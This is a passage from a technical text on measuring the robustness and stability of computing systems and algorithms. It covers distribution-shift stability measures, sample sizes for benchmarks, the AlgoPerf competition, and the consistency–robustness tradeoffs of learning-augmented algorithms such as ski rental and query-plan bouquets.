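A higher R is worse here, so for throughput R is the negative of the score. If the cost follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the stability is (y − μ)²/(2s²). This is again the squared distance from the threshold divided by the variance, with an extra factor of 2 in the denominator because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about half the chi-square distance for small shifts.

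A direct search through all possible distributions Q would be impractical. A theorem by Donsker and Varadhan reduces it to a search for one number, λ. Given n recorded costs R₁, …, Rₙ, the estimate is the highest value, over all λ, of

λy − log((1/n) Σ exp(λRᵢ))

A computer can find the best λ by bisection. The worst mix then gives each recorded loss Rᵢ a weight proportional to exp(λRᵢ), so the cases with larger losses gain weight. In the example, with a lowest acceptable mean of 60 requests per second, the estimate is 0.037 for A and 0.104 for C, so C can withstand a shift almost three times as large.

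An evaluator could judge whether 0.104 is a comfortable margin by calculating the same divergence between the workload mixes of past months. The ranking still depends on the threshold, because A and C have the same guaranteed mean at about 62 requests per second. C is more stable if the evaluator accepts 60, and A is more stable if the evaluator requires 63.

### Why large degradations are harder to assess

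A threshold further from the mean requires a larger λ, and the sum then depends mostly on the few most expensive cases, which are rare in any sample. Namkoong and colleagues work out the consequences for costs whose probability of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−rt). Apart from logarithmic factors, the error of the best possible estimator shrinks in proportion to

n^(−min(1/2, α/(ry)))

where α, between 1/2 and 1, describes the shape of the distribution. For a moderate threshold the exponent is −1/2, so four times as many measurements halve the error. If the threshold is high enough to make it −1/4, halving the error takes sixteen times as many. Their estimator achieves this rate, and they prove that no other can avoid the slowdown. Costs with lighter tails, including any cost with a fixed maximum, have the usual exponent of −1/2 at every threshold, but the error can still be large when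 λ is large.

A small sample also limits the shifts that reweighting can represent. Reweighting n measurements gives a divergence from equal weights of at most log n, which is about 1.6 for five workloads, and it cannot bring the average below the lowest score. If the lowest acceptable mean is 15 requests per second, the estimated stability of A is infinite, but only because none of the five workloads was that slow.

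### A learned scheduler and a simple rule

Namkoong and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated queue in which one server handles three types of job. Each job incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the time it spends in the system, and the penalty is larger for some types than for others. The learned scheduler was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future penalty from each possible choice. It trained on simulations with constant arrival and service rates.

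The main alternative was a fixed rule called generalized cμ. For the oldest waiting job of each type, it multiplies how fast the job's cost is rising by how fast the server completes jobs of that type, then serves the job with the highest product. A third scheduler served jobs in order of arrival. The threshold was an average cost of 3,721, about twice the DQN's average.

| Scheduler | Average cost | Stability |
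|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1,862 | 0.157 |
| Generalized cμ rule | 1,929 | 0.212 |
| Order of arrival | 2,346 | 0.039 |

The DQN had the lowest average cost under its training conditions, but the cμ rule could withstand a larger shift. Namkoong and colleagues then simulated five specific shifts, including a sudden rise in arrivals and a gradual slowdown of the server. The cμ rule was considerably more robust than the DQN, even though it kept using the old service speeds after they had changed. They caution that stability may not predict differences in performance well when the actual shift is unlike the worst case.

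The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the paper, Namkoong and colleagues reported a stability of 0.236 for the cμ rule and 0.225 for the DQN at the same threshold. For order of arrival they reported 0.108, nearly three times the later figure. The average costs hardly differ between the versions, so the change probably comes from the rare expensive runs, which affect the estimate most.

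Namkoong and colleagues also ranked the schedulers by CVaR and by the worst average cost within a fixed divergence. Both rankings changed with the settings, which they treat as a reason to prefer stability. But stability and the worst average cost within a fixed divergence describe the same curve, so if one ranking changes somewhere along it, the other does too. Their plot of stability covers thresholds from about 3,000 to 4,000. At a threshold of 1,900, the cμ rule would already be over the limit, and the DQN would be the more stable of the two.

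### Changes that reweighting leaves out

An adversary who can reweight everything may produce mixes that would never occur. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* therefore lets the evaluator choose which parts of the distribution may change, such as clinical practice but not the patient population. The choice affects the result. Namkoong and colleagues applied their measure to models that predict doctor's visits. One model looked more stable than another when they allowed shifts in a particular list of ten variables, but the two performed similarly in later years.

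Reweighting can't account for a workload that the evaluator never tested, because any mix that includes it has infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the tested mix. For example, if new keys arrive below the existing ones in a learned index, lookups become slower than in any earlier measurement, so no weighted average of the old scores can match the slowdown.

Some researchers measure a shift by how far the data themselves have to move. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, define stability as the smallest such perturbation of the recorded data that causes a given deterioration in performance. Their definition covers corrupted data as well as changes in the mix. Such methods require a reasonable measure of the distance between one case and another, and Duchi and Namkoong warn that the calculations are often difficult.

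Using a different distance doesn't supply the missing evidence, however. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies a linear model whose test environments can shift in directions absent from the training environments. The training data are then compatible with several values of the worst-case error. In the paper's tests on gene-expression data, existing robust methods fell further short as the share of data from unseen environments grew.

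The derivation also assumes that the scores stay fixed while the weights change. If a system retrains, its score on each workload depends on the mix it last trained on, so the derivation can be wrong in either direction. System A might retrain after workload 5 becomes common, speed up on it and stay well above its guaranteed mean. It might also stop reaching 120 requests per second on workload 1, much as Kraska's hypothetical database slowed down on one query. The variance of the original scores does not predict the scores after retraining, but an evaluator can measure them by retraining the system on several mixes and testing it on every workload each time.

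Users can also change their requests in response to the system. If A's users give up on workload 5 because it is slow, A's average over the remaining four workloads rises to 82.5 requests per second, although some users no longer get the service they wanted. C's users might have no reason to give it up. The two systems would then have different mixes because they perform differently, and an operator could not choose between them by comparing them at the same ρ.

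## How many workloads an evaluator needs

The calculations for systems A, B and C treated the five workloads as the only ones that mattered. More often, the tested workloads are a sample of the much larger set that users might run, and another five would have given different results. The number of workloads an evaluator needs depends on the measure, but five is very few for estimating either the spread or the worst case.

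### The spread and the worst case

Suppose the scores in the larger set follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An evaluator picks n workloads at random and computes the variance of their scores, s², dividing by n − 1. Then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 5, this ratio lies between 0.48 and 11.14 in 95% of samples, so the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from s√(4/11.14), or 0.6s, to s√(4/0.48), or 2.9s.

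A's standard deviation is 41 when computed this way, so its interval runs from about 25 to 118 requests per second. C's is 9.6, and its interval runs from about 6 to 28. The two intervals overlap slightly, even though A's estimate is more than four times C's.

| Workloads tested | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of s | Average distance of the worst score from the mean, in units of σ | Chance of missing a problem that affects 5% of workloads |
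|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 1.9 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 2.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 2.5 | 0.6% |

Worst-case scores from suites of different sizes can't be compared directly. If a system averages 100 requests per second across workloads, with a standard deviation of 20, its slowest result will average about 77 in a suite of five workloads and about 55 in a suite of 50.

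An evaluator with 50 scores can compare them with a suite of five by averaging the minimum over all subsets of five. The i-th lowest of n scores is the lowest in a random subset of m with probability C(n − i, m − 1)/C(n, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The lowest of the 50 scores therefore gets a weight of 10%. The average of the worst 20% is less sensitive to suite size than the minimum is. It falls about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean for five workloads and 1.4 for 50.

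The last column of the table doesn't depend on performance being normally distributed. If a performance cliff affects one workload in 20, a random sample of five will probably include no affected workloads, and an evaluator needs 59 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

The interval for σ depends on a normal distribution, but running times often have a long tail of slow cases. The standard error of s², as a share of σ², is √(2/(n − 1) + κ/n), where κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Reducing this error to 20% takes 51 workloads for a normal distribution, where κ is 0, and about 200 for an exponential distribution, where κ is 6. Taking logarithms of the times first often helps because it shortens the tail.

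### Noise between runs

Scores also vary between repeated runs of the same workload, for example because other programs are using the machine. Suppose an evaluator runs each workload r times and averages the results. The variance of these averages includes both the true variance between workloads and the run variance divided by r. The corrected estimate is therefore

variance between workloads = s² − sᵣ²/r

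where s² is now the variance of the workload averages and sᵣ² is the variance between runs of one workload, averaged over all workloads.

For B, s² would be 2.5 without noise. The run noise assumed earlier, with a standard deviation of 1.5 requests per second, raises its expected value to 4.75 with one run per workload, or 2.95 with five. Subtracting 2.25/5 = 0.45 from 2.95 recovers the 2.5. The correction needs at least two runs per workload, because differences between workloads can't be separated from noise with a single run of each. For a very steady system the result can be negative, which means the evaluator has found no measurable difference between workloads.

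Extra runs are a poor substitute for extra workloads. Suppose an evaluation is limited to 50 runs, and the run variance is as large as the variance between workloads. With five workloads and ten runs of each, the standard error of the corrected variance is about 78% of the true variance between workloads. With 25 workloads and two runs of each, it is about 46%. The second plan is better unless workloads are difficult to prepare.

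Noise also makes the worst case look worse than it is. If 50 workloads all had the same true score and the evaluator ran each one once, the lowest result would average 2.2 standard deviations of run-to-run noise below that score. Evaluators can avoid this bias by rerunning the worst workload and scoring it only on the new results.

### Pass-or-fail results

If a pass is scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Squaring a 1 or a 0 doesn't change it, so the mean of the squares is also p, and subtracting the square of the mean gives p − p². Two models that both answer 80% of questions correctly therefore have the same variance, 0.16, even if one model's failures are all in a single subject and the other's are spread across every subject.

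Grouping the questions by subject before computing the variance shows how unevenly a model performs across subjects. Suppose there are five subjects with 100 questions each. One model scores 80% on every subject, while another scores 100% on three, 60% on the fourth and 40% on the fifth. Both average 80%, but the standard deviation across subjects is 0 for the first model and about 25 percentage points for the second.

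Each group needs enough questions, because small groups make a steady model look erratic. Even if a model has the same 80% chance on every question, its measured accuracy on a group of m questions has a standard deviation of √(0.16/m). That is 4 percentage points with 100 questions per group, but nearly 13 with ten. This variation is another form of run noise, and the evaluator can subtract it in the same way.

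A statistical model can also separate the two sources of variation. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, assume that a model's true accuracy on each task comes from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The true accuracies then have variance p(1 − p)/(α + β + 1), where p is now their mean, α/(α + β). A large α + β means the model performs about equally well on all tasks.

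The estimates depend on what the evaluator assumes about α and β beforehand, and in one of the paper's examples those assumptions change the conclusion. Two models each answer 50% of the questions correctly on two large tasks. On a third task with only 200 questions, the first gets 100 right and the second 115. The second model's true accuracy on that task is slightly higher. Longjohn and colleagues first use the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the questions within each task at random and recalculates the average. The bootstrap's 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The beta-binomial model's interval excludes zero, which they present as the correct conclusion. But their starting assumptions already favoured the second model, putting the first's accuracy at about 50% and the second's at 52.5%. With the first model's assumptions for both, the estimated difference would be only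 about 0.1 percentage points and the interval would include zero.

The bootstrap in this example keeps the three tasks fixed, so its interval covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions but not the uncertainty about how the models would compare on other tasks. Covering both requires resampling the tasks as well, and three are far too few for this to work well.

### How evaluators choose workloads

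All these calculations assume that the workloads are a random sample. An evaluator can come close to this by drawing them from a log of past use, but the sample then represents the past. Evaluators can instead hold some workloads back until the systems are final, pick workloads for their difficulty, or perturb existing ones, as Zhao and colleagues do to generate drift of a chosen size. A suite of deliberately hard workloads can uncover failures sooner, but its mean and variance don't estimate those of ordinary use.

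Perturbed workloads also provide less information than their number suggests, because a system that does well on one version of a workload will probably do well on the others. If n workloads come in families of m versions, and scores within a family have a correlation of ρ, their mean score is about as precise as the mean over n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated workloads. With eight families of four and a correlation of 0.8, the 32 workloads give about the same precision as nine unrelated ones.

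*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* presents AlgoPerf, a benchmark that compares training algorithms (the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights) by how quickly they bring a network to a target level of performance. Its eight fixed workloads are two image classifiers, two speech recognizers, and one network each for translation, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting ad clicks and predicting molecular properties. Entrants know all eight in advance and could tune their algorithms to them, so the designers also wanted variants that entrants couldn't prepare for.

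They first tried to generate variants at random, starting with the molecule workload. They drew 60 networks with different layer sizes, activation functions and other features, and trained each with 100 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, for a total of 6,000 training runs. Only 16 of the networks got within 10% of the original's target score in the time allowed. On nearly all of these, the best settings for the original network did about as well as the best ones found for the variant, so the variants added little to the test. The designers would also have had to repeat the whole process each time they revised the distribution, and they didn't know which changes would make a difference, so they gave up on random generation.

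Instead, they made three variants of each workload by hand. Each variant had to resemble changes that practitioners make, remain trainable, and need different settings from the original. To test the last requirement, they trained the original and the variant with the same 200 combinations of settings for NadamW, a widely used training algorithm, and checked how the best combination for one ranked on the other. For translation, the original's best combination ranked below more than 70 others on each variant and failed completely on two of the three. For two variants of one image classifier, the best combination was the same as the original's, but they accepted both variants because a separate test showed that the best learning rate had changed. The 24 variants therefore differ greatly in how severely they test an algorithm.

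### What the AlgoPerf competition showed

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results of the first competition, which attracted 18 entries. Once the entries were final, the organizers drew six held-out workloads from the variants, one for each dataset. An algorithm gets full credit on a fixed workload if it is the fastest, none if it takes at least four times as long as the fastest, and a proportionate amount in between. It loses that credit if it fails on the corresponding held-out workload, which includes taking more than four times as long as the fastest algorithm there. Its score is its average credit over the eight fixed workloads.

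In the main category, which had eleven algorithms including the baseline, this rule cancelled seven results. Ignoring the held-out workloads would only have swapped the algorithms in seventh and eighth place. Kasimbeg and colleagues conclude that held-out workloads are probably not worth the large computing and engineering effort they take, and propose replacing the six with one or two more fixed workloads. They also acknowledge that the held-out workloads may have discouraged entrants from overfitting to the fixed ones. That would also explain why the held-out workloads had so little effect on the ranking.

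The effect on the scores was larger than on the ranking. The winner, based on Distributed Shampoo, scored 0.78, and Schedule Free AdamW came second with 0.71. Schedule Free AdamW had lost its credit for the molecule workload because it was about five times slower than the fastest algorithm on the held-out variant. With that credit restored, the published running times give it a score of about 0.77, so nearly all of the winner's lead came from one held-out workload.

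If the molecule workload is left out, Schedule Free AdamW ranks first, by 0.81 to 0.77. Removing any other one of the eight workloads doesn't change the winner, and Kasimbeg and colleagues consider the rankings largely stable. However, the rankings changed substantially when only three workloads were used. The baseline scored 0.57 and stayed behind the winner whichever workload was left out, so eight workloads were enough to show that the winner was better than the baseline, but not to separate the top two with much confidence.

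The organizers repeated each test five times with different random seeds and used the median time. On one of the image classifiers, the winner and the baseline each reached the target in only one or two of the five repeats, so both medians counted as failures. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that three repeats would be enough and would save 40% of the computing. The loss of precision is small. An algorithm that succeeds in 40% of attempts has a 32% chance of passing with five repeats and a 35% chance with three. The saved computing could be used to run additional workloads.

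*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a revised version of the benchmark that adds a language-modelling workload and uses newer hardware and different time limits. A wider range of workloads still doesn't test everything that matters in use. Kasimbeg and colleagues note that the competition didn't measure how well the trained networks cope with distribution shift.

### Measuring how hard a dataset is

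If evaluators could measure a workload's difficulty in advance, they could choose a few workloads that cover the whole range. In *How Hard Can Indexing Be?*, Zhang, Tang and Ailamaki (2026) tested 25 measures of difficulty for learned indexes, using six indexes and ten real datasets of 200 million keys each. They scored each measure from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right) on whether an index was slower on the datasets the measure rated as harder, with larger penalties for worse mistakes. They found none of the measures fully satisfactory.

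The best single-number measure counts the straight lines needed to follow the curve of key positions to within 32 places. It scored 0.50 on average, but ranged from 0.91 for the index FINEdex to 0.02 for the index XIndex. An earlier proposal adds a second count with a tolerance of 4,096 places and rates one dataset as harder than another only if neither count contradicts this. It scored 0.71, but left 12 of the 45 pairs of datasets unranked. A combination of three numbers scored highest, at 0.83, but left 15 pairs unranked.

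The measures conflict because the indexes handle prediction errors differently. FINEdex searches around the predicted position, so it is slow where the curve is locally irregular. LIPP stores each key exactly where its model predicts and adds a new node when two keys collide, so its speed depends more on the number of collisions. By both line counts, a set of software repository numbers is harder than a set of map history numbers, yet LIPP handled 7.1 million lookups per second on the first and 5.6 million on the second. A dataset's difficulty depends partly on the index, so a suite that covers the range of difficulty well for one index may not for another.

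Zhang and colleagues also found that the ten datasets cluster in a few regions of the difficulty scales. As far as they know, these ten include every dataset used in recent work on learned indexes, so readers may learn little from published results about the conditions in between. Evaluators can't yet fill the gaps reliably with synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues generated datasets to match the two line counts of the real ones. One matched its original almost exactly, but LIPP's speed on it differed by 59%.

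## Proven limits on combining peak performance with worst-case guarantees

An evaluator who tests 50 workloads can still miss the one on which a system does worst. A proof can cover every possible input, but only for algorithms simple enough to analyse mathematically. Since about 2018, researchers have proved guarantees for algorithms that receive a prediction of unknown accuracy, usually from a trained model. For some problems, they have also proved how much worst-case performance an algorithm must give up to do well when its predictions are right.

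### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

The theory builds on online algorithms, which make decisions before seeing all their input. An online algorithm's competitive ratio is the largest ratio, over all inputs, of its cost to the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. It is therefore a worst slowdown relative to the best, where the best alternative knows the future.

With a prediction, the ratio also depends on how good the prediction is. Let x be the true value of some unknown quantity, y the prediction, ALG(x, y) the algorithm's cost and OPT(x) the lowest possible cost. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, give the usual definitions:

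- Consistency: the highest value of ALG(x, x)/OPT(x) over all x, so the prediction is always right
- Robustness: the highest value of ALG(x, y)/OPT(x) over all x and y, so the prediction can be arbitrarily wrong
- Smoothness: the ratio rises gradually as the prediction error η = |x − y| grows

Both ratios are at least 1, and lower is better. Consistency here is a guarantee about peak performance, unrelated to the flat running times that Wiener and colleagues called consistency. Smoothness is a proven form of graceful degradation.

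### Ski rental

The standard example is a skier who must decide whether to rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how long the season will last. A company choosing between paying for cloud servers on demand and reserving them for a year has much the same problem.

Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is the break-even rule, which is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. The skier then never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. With a prediction, the obvious rule is to buy on the first day if the model predicts at least b days and otherwise to rent throughout. This rule has a consistency of 1, but its robustness is infinite. If skis cost 100, the model predicts 99 days and the season lasts 10,000, the skier pays 10,000 instead of 100. Choosing between the two rules by coin toss still gives an average cost of about 5,100.

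Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina propose a rule with a parameter λ between 0 and 1 in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024), the corrected version of a 2018 conference paper. If the model predicts at least b days, the skier buys on day λb, rounded up. Otherwise, the skier buys on day b/λ, rounded up, if the season lasts that long. A smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200.

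| Predicted days | Actual days | Break-even rule | Rule with prediction | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 199 | 149 | 100 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 149 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 200 | 199 | 299 | 100 |

When the model correctly predicts a long season, the skier pays at most λb in rent plus b for the skis, so the consistency is 1 + λ. If the model wrongly predicts a long season, the worst case is a season that ends on the day the skier buys. The skier has then paid about (1 + λ)b instead of λb, a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. If the model wrongly predicts a short season, the worst case is a season that reaches day b/λ, and the ratio is again 1 + 1/λ. For λ = 0.5, the guarantees are 1.5 and 3, and the worst ratios in the table are 1.49 and 2.99.

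Kumar and colleagues also bound the ratio for errors of any size. It is at most the smaller of 1 + 1/λ and

1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) OPT)

With λ = 0.5 and an error equal to 20% of the lowest possible cost, the ratio is at most 1.9. Benomar and Perchet later showed that 1 + λ can replace the factor 1/(1 − λ), which lowers this bound to 1.8. The improvement is much larger for a cautious skier, with the factor falling from 10 to 1.9 at λ = 0.9.

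The guarantees can also show what happens when a model's accuracy declines. Suppose the model is right in a share Q of seasons about whether the season will last b days, and every season costs as much as its guarantee allows. The average ratio is then

Q(1 + λ) + (1 − Q)(1 + 1/λ)

If Q is 0.9, the best choice is λ = 1/3, which gives an average ratio of 1.6, compared with 2 for the break-even rule. If the climate changes and Q falls to 0.6 while the skier keeps λ at 1/3, the average rises to 2.4 and the standard deviation of the ratio rises from 0.8 to 1.3. The rule with λ has a better average guarantee than the break-even rule only while Q is above 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 here. Most real mistakes would cost less than the worst case, so the true threshold is probably lower.

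### Why no rule avoids the tradeoff

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proves that any fixed rule with a consistency of 1 + λ has a robustness of at least 1 + 1/λ when b is large. Two earlier papers contain the same result.

Suppose the model predicts a very long season and a rule guarantees a ratio of at most 1.5 if the prediction is right. With b = 100, the skier can spend at most 150, so the skier must buy by day 51. On that day, the skier cannot tell whether the season is about to end or will continue for months. If it ends on day 51, the skier has paid 150 when 51 would have been enough, a ratio of 2.94. Buying earlier makes the ratio worse. The rule of Kumar and colleagues reaches 2.99, so it can be improved very little.

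A rule can do better by choosing the purchase day at random, because no single season length is then the worst for every choice. Wei and Zhang show that a randomized rule with robustness γ must have a consistency of at least

γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1))

For a robustness of 3, this gives 1.22, compared with 1.5 for a fixed rule. A randomized rule by Kumar and colleagues essentially reaches this limit when b is large. The 2018 version slightly overstated the rule's robustness, and the correction raises the bound by a factor of 1 + 1/b, or 1% for b = 100. The ratios refer to the average over the random choices, so an individual skier can do worse.

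### Problems where the price is lower

Good consistency worsens robustness much more in some problems than in others. Wei and Zhang also studied how to schedule several jobs of unknown length on one computer to minimize the sum of their completion times. Without predictions, the computer can give every unfinished job an equal share of the processor. For two jobs, the total is then at most 4/3 of the minimum. If a scheduler must be optimal whenever its predictions are right, its robustness worsens to 2. If it may be 10% worse than optimal, its robustness can be about 1.63. Wei and Zhang prove that no algorithm can achieve a better tradeoff for two jobs. With 100 jobs, a scheduler that must be optimal whenever its predictions are right has a robustness of at least 100, compared with 1.98 for equal sharing.

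In caching, the tradeoff disappears if constant factors are ignored. A full cache of k pages must discard one whenever a new page arrives. The best choice is the page whose next request is furthest in the future, which a model can try to predict. Wei and Zhang point out that Lykouris and Vassilvitskii had already found an algorithm whose number of misses is within a constant factor of the minimum when predictions are perfect, and within a factor proportional to log k however bad they are. No algorithm without predictions can guarantee better than a factor of order log k. A learned cache may still involve a tradeoff in practice, though, because an operator would notice a constant factor of two.

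Searching a sorted array, the task of the learned index, is another favourable case. *Learning-Augmented Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (Angelopoulos and Simon, 2025) uses it as an introductory example. In an array of n elements, binary search takes a number of steps proportional to log n, while a search that starts at the predicted position takes a number proportional to log η, where η is the prediction error. Because η can't exceed n, even a useless prediction increases the number of steps by at most a constant factor. In the earlier example of an outdated index, the search took about 34 comparisons instead of 21.

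These problems differ in how much damage a mistake does before the algorithm can correct it. A wrong guess in a search wastes one comparison but still provides some information, while in ski rental, buying the skis too early can't be undone.

### Brittle algorithms

Researchers call an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm has both better consistency and better robustness. Consistency measures performance only under perfect predictions, and robustness only under the worst possible ones. Real predictions are nearly always slightly wrong, and some Pareto-optimal algorithms perform very badly on them. An algorithm is brittle if any prediction error, however small, raises its worst-case ratio to its robustness value.

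Benomar and Perchet demonstrate this on the problem of finding an object on a straight road when its direction and distance are unknown. The best fixed strategy without predictions is to search alternately in each direction, doubling the distance each time, which requires traveling at most nine times the direct distance to the object. A Pareto-optimal algorithm by Angelopoulos adjusts the turning points so that one falls exactly on the object's predicted position. Its consistency is 3 and its robustness is 9, so it appears to improve peak performance without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

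Suppose the prediction places the object 1,000 metres to the east. If the object is there, the searcher walks about 3,000 metres in total, including the earlier, shorter trips. If it is at 1,001 metres, the searcher turns back one metre short of it, goes 2,000 metres west of the starting point, and finds it only after returning east, having walked about 9,000 metres. If it is at 999 metres, the searcher passes it on the way to 1,000. An evaluator who tested only predictions that were slightly too high would therefore not see the jump in distance walked.

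The ski rental rule above isn't brittle, as its error bound shows, but for some other problems every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle. In the 2024 conference paper *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for a trader who gradually converts a sum of money into another currency, using a prediction of the highest exchange rate. They note that such an algorithm may often do worse than the best algorithm that doesn't use predictions.

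### Repairs and their cost

In the road example, searching a fixed distance beyond the predicted position would help, but the ratio would still jump just past the new turning point. If the searcher turns back at 1,100 metres instead of 1,000, the consistency worsens from 3 to 3.2, and the ratio jumps when the object is at 1,101 metres. Benomar and Perchet therefore make the margin random by multiplying the prediction by 1 + mξ, where m sets the typical size of the margin and ξ is a random number with an average of 1. With m = 0.5, the consistency becomes 4 and the robustness remains 9. For an object at 1,001 metres, the average ratio is at most about 4.02.

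The random margin removes the sudden drop in performance, but it makes performance vary between runs. If the object is at 1,050 metres, the average ratio is at most 5.1, but in 17% of searches the margin is too small and the searcher walks more than eight times the direct distance. A single run on each workload could easily miss these searches, so an evaluator would have to repeat the test many times.

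Elenter and colleagues let the user decide how performance should depend on the error by supplying a profile, which sets the worst acceptable ratio for each range of the true value. Their algorithm determines whether any strategy can satisfy the profile and, if so, produces one. If not, the user can relax all the limits by the same factor until a strategy exists. A profile can be asymmetric, for example if a trader worries more about a market falling short of the prediction than exceeding it.

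Suppose a trader has one dollar, the exchange rate is always between 1 and 100 euros, and the predicted maximum is 50. The trader insists on getting at least a fifth of what the best rate would have brought. The next table shows how many euros each of three strategies guarantees: the one with the best possible guarantee at exactly 50, one from the profile algorithm that requires the same ratio everywhere between 45 and 55, and the best one without a prediction.

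| Actual maximum rate | Pareto-optimal | Profile for 45 to 55 | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.99 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| 49.99 | 10.0 | 29.5 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 34.4 | 29.5 | 13.8 |
| 54.99 | 34.4 | 32.5 | 15.2 |

Up to a rate of 50, the Pareto-optimal strategy exchanges only as much as is required to guarantee a fifth and saves the rest of the dollar for the predicted maximum. If the rate peaks at 49.99 and then collapses to 1, the savings are nearly worthless. The profile strategy's guarantee is about 14% lower at exactly 50 but almost three times as high at 49.99. Its guarantee still drops sharply, but at 45 instead of next to the prediction. More steps in the profile would make the decline more gradual.

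In some problems, brittleness is a fault of a particular algorithm. In one-max-search, a seller must accept one price from a sequence and cannot return to a rejected one. Benomar and Perchet show that a known Pareto-optimal algorithm for this problem is brittle. If prices range from 1 to 100, one version guarantees half the highest price when the prediction is right and 2% of it when the prediction is wrong. Given a prediction of 50, it rejects 49.90 and may end up with 1. Their randomized repair lowers both guarantees by the same factor, for example to about 39% and 1.6%. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) presents a deterministic algorithm that is both Pareto-optimal and smooth, which shows that this loss in the guarantees was unnecessary.

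Even when algorithms are not brittle, consistency and robustness may not be enough to choose between them. In ski rental with λ = 0.5, a skier who receives a short prediction can buy on any day from 100 to 200 without changing either guarantee. In a season of 120 days, buying on day 100 costs 199 and waiting until day 200 costs 120. In a season of 250 days, the same choices cost 199 and 299. Benomar and Perchet find that the later purchase gives the best smoothness but worse average performance under their assumptions about how often the prediction is right. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes more generally that a problem may have a class of Pareto-optimal algorithms, none smoother than the others for every prediction error.

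### Query plans with a guaranteed slowdown

Database researchers have proved similar guarantees for query optimizers. An optimizer's prediction is its estimate of a query's selectivities (the shares of rows let through). If P(e) is the best plan for the estimate e and a is the true value, Maximum Sub-Optimality is the highest value, over all e and a, of

cost of P(e) at a / cost of P(a) at a

This is the same quantity as robustness in ski rental. A conventional optimizer is like the skier who simply trusts the prediction. It chooses the best plan if its estimates and cost model are right, but if they are wrong, there is no fixed limit on how much worse its plan can be than the best one.

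Haritsa's *Robust Query Processing in Database Systems* describes the plan bouquet, a technique that doesn't use uncertain selectivity estimates. Before the query runs, the database works out which plan would take the least work at each possible selectivity. It then sets a series of execution budgets, each twice the previous one, and finds the best plan for the highest selectivity that each budget can cover. When the query arrives, the database runs the plan for the smallest budget. If the plan uses up its budget without finishing, the database moves to the next budget and, if necessary, discards the partial results and changes plans.

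Haritsa's example is a query for orders of cheap parts, where the share of parts below the price limit is uncertain. If the true share is 5%, the database stops one plan at about 96,000 cost units, stops a second at 190,000, and finishes with a third. The abandoned work adds 78% to the cost of the ideal plan. Over all possible shares, the bouquet's worst slowdown is a factor of 3.6. The conventional optimizer's worst slowdown is a factor of around 100, which occurs when it estimates that many parts are cheap but almost none are.

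The general guarantee for one uncertain selectivity is 4. Suppose the budgets are a, ar, ar² and so on, and the query finishes on the k-th attempt. The attempts cost at most a + ar + … + arᵏ⁻¹ in total, which is less than arᵏ/(r − 1). The previous budget, arᵏ⁻², wasn't enough even for the best plan, so the ideal cost is higher than that. Dividing the two gives a slowdown below

r²/(r − 1)

This is 4.5 for r = 1.5, 4 for r = 2 and 4.5 for r = 3, so doubling is the best choice.

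Haritsa also proves that no other fixed sequence of budgets can guarantee less than 4. Let Aⱼ be the total budget used after j attempts. A query might need only slightly more than the j-th budget, so a guarantee of f requires Aⱼ₊₁ ≤ f(Aⱼ − Aⱼ₋₁). If Yⱼ = Aⱼ₊₁/Aⱼ is the factor by which the total grows, then Yⱼ ≤ f(1 − 1/Yⱼ₋₁). Because 1 − 1/z is never more than z/4 for positive z, Yⱼ ≤ (f/4)Yⱼ₋₁. If f is below 4, the growth factor shrinks at every step and eventually drops below 1. But the total can't fall, so such a guarantee is impossible if the range of budgets a query might need is wide enough.

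With several uncertain selectivities, many plans can be optimal at the same cost level, and the database may have to try all of them before increasing the budget. The guarantee then depends on the number of such plans, which varies with the database and the hardware. A later technique, SpillBound, removes this dependence. As Haritsa reports in his tutorial, its slowdown is at most

D² + 3D

where D is the number of conditions with uncertain selectivities. The limit is 4 for D = 1, 10 for D = 2 and 18 for D = 3. By D = 10 it is 130, which is still far below the millionfold slowdown possible with a conventional optimizer but would hardly satisfy a user.

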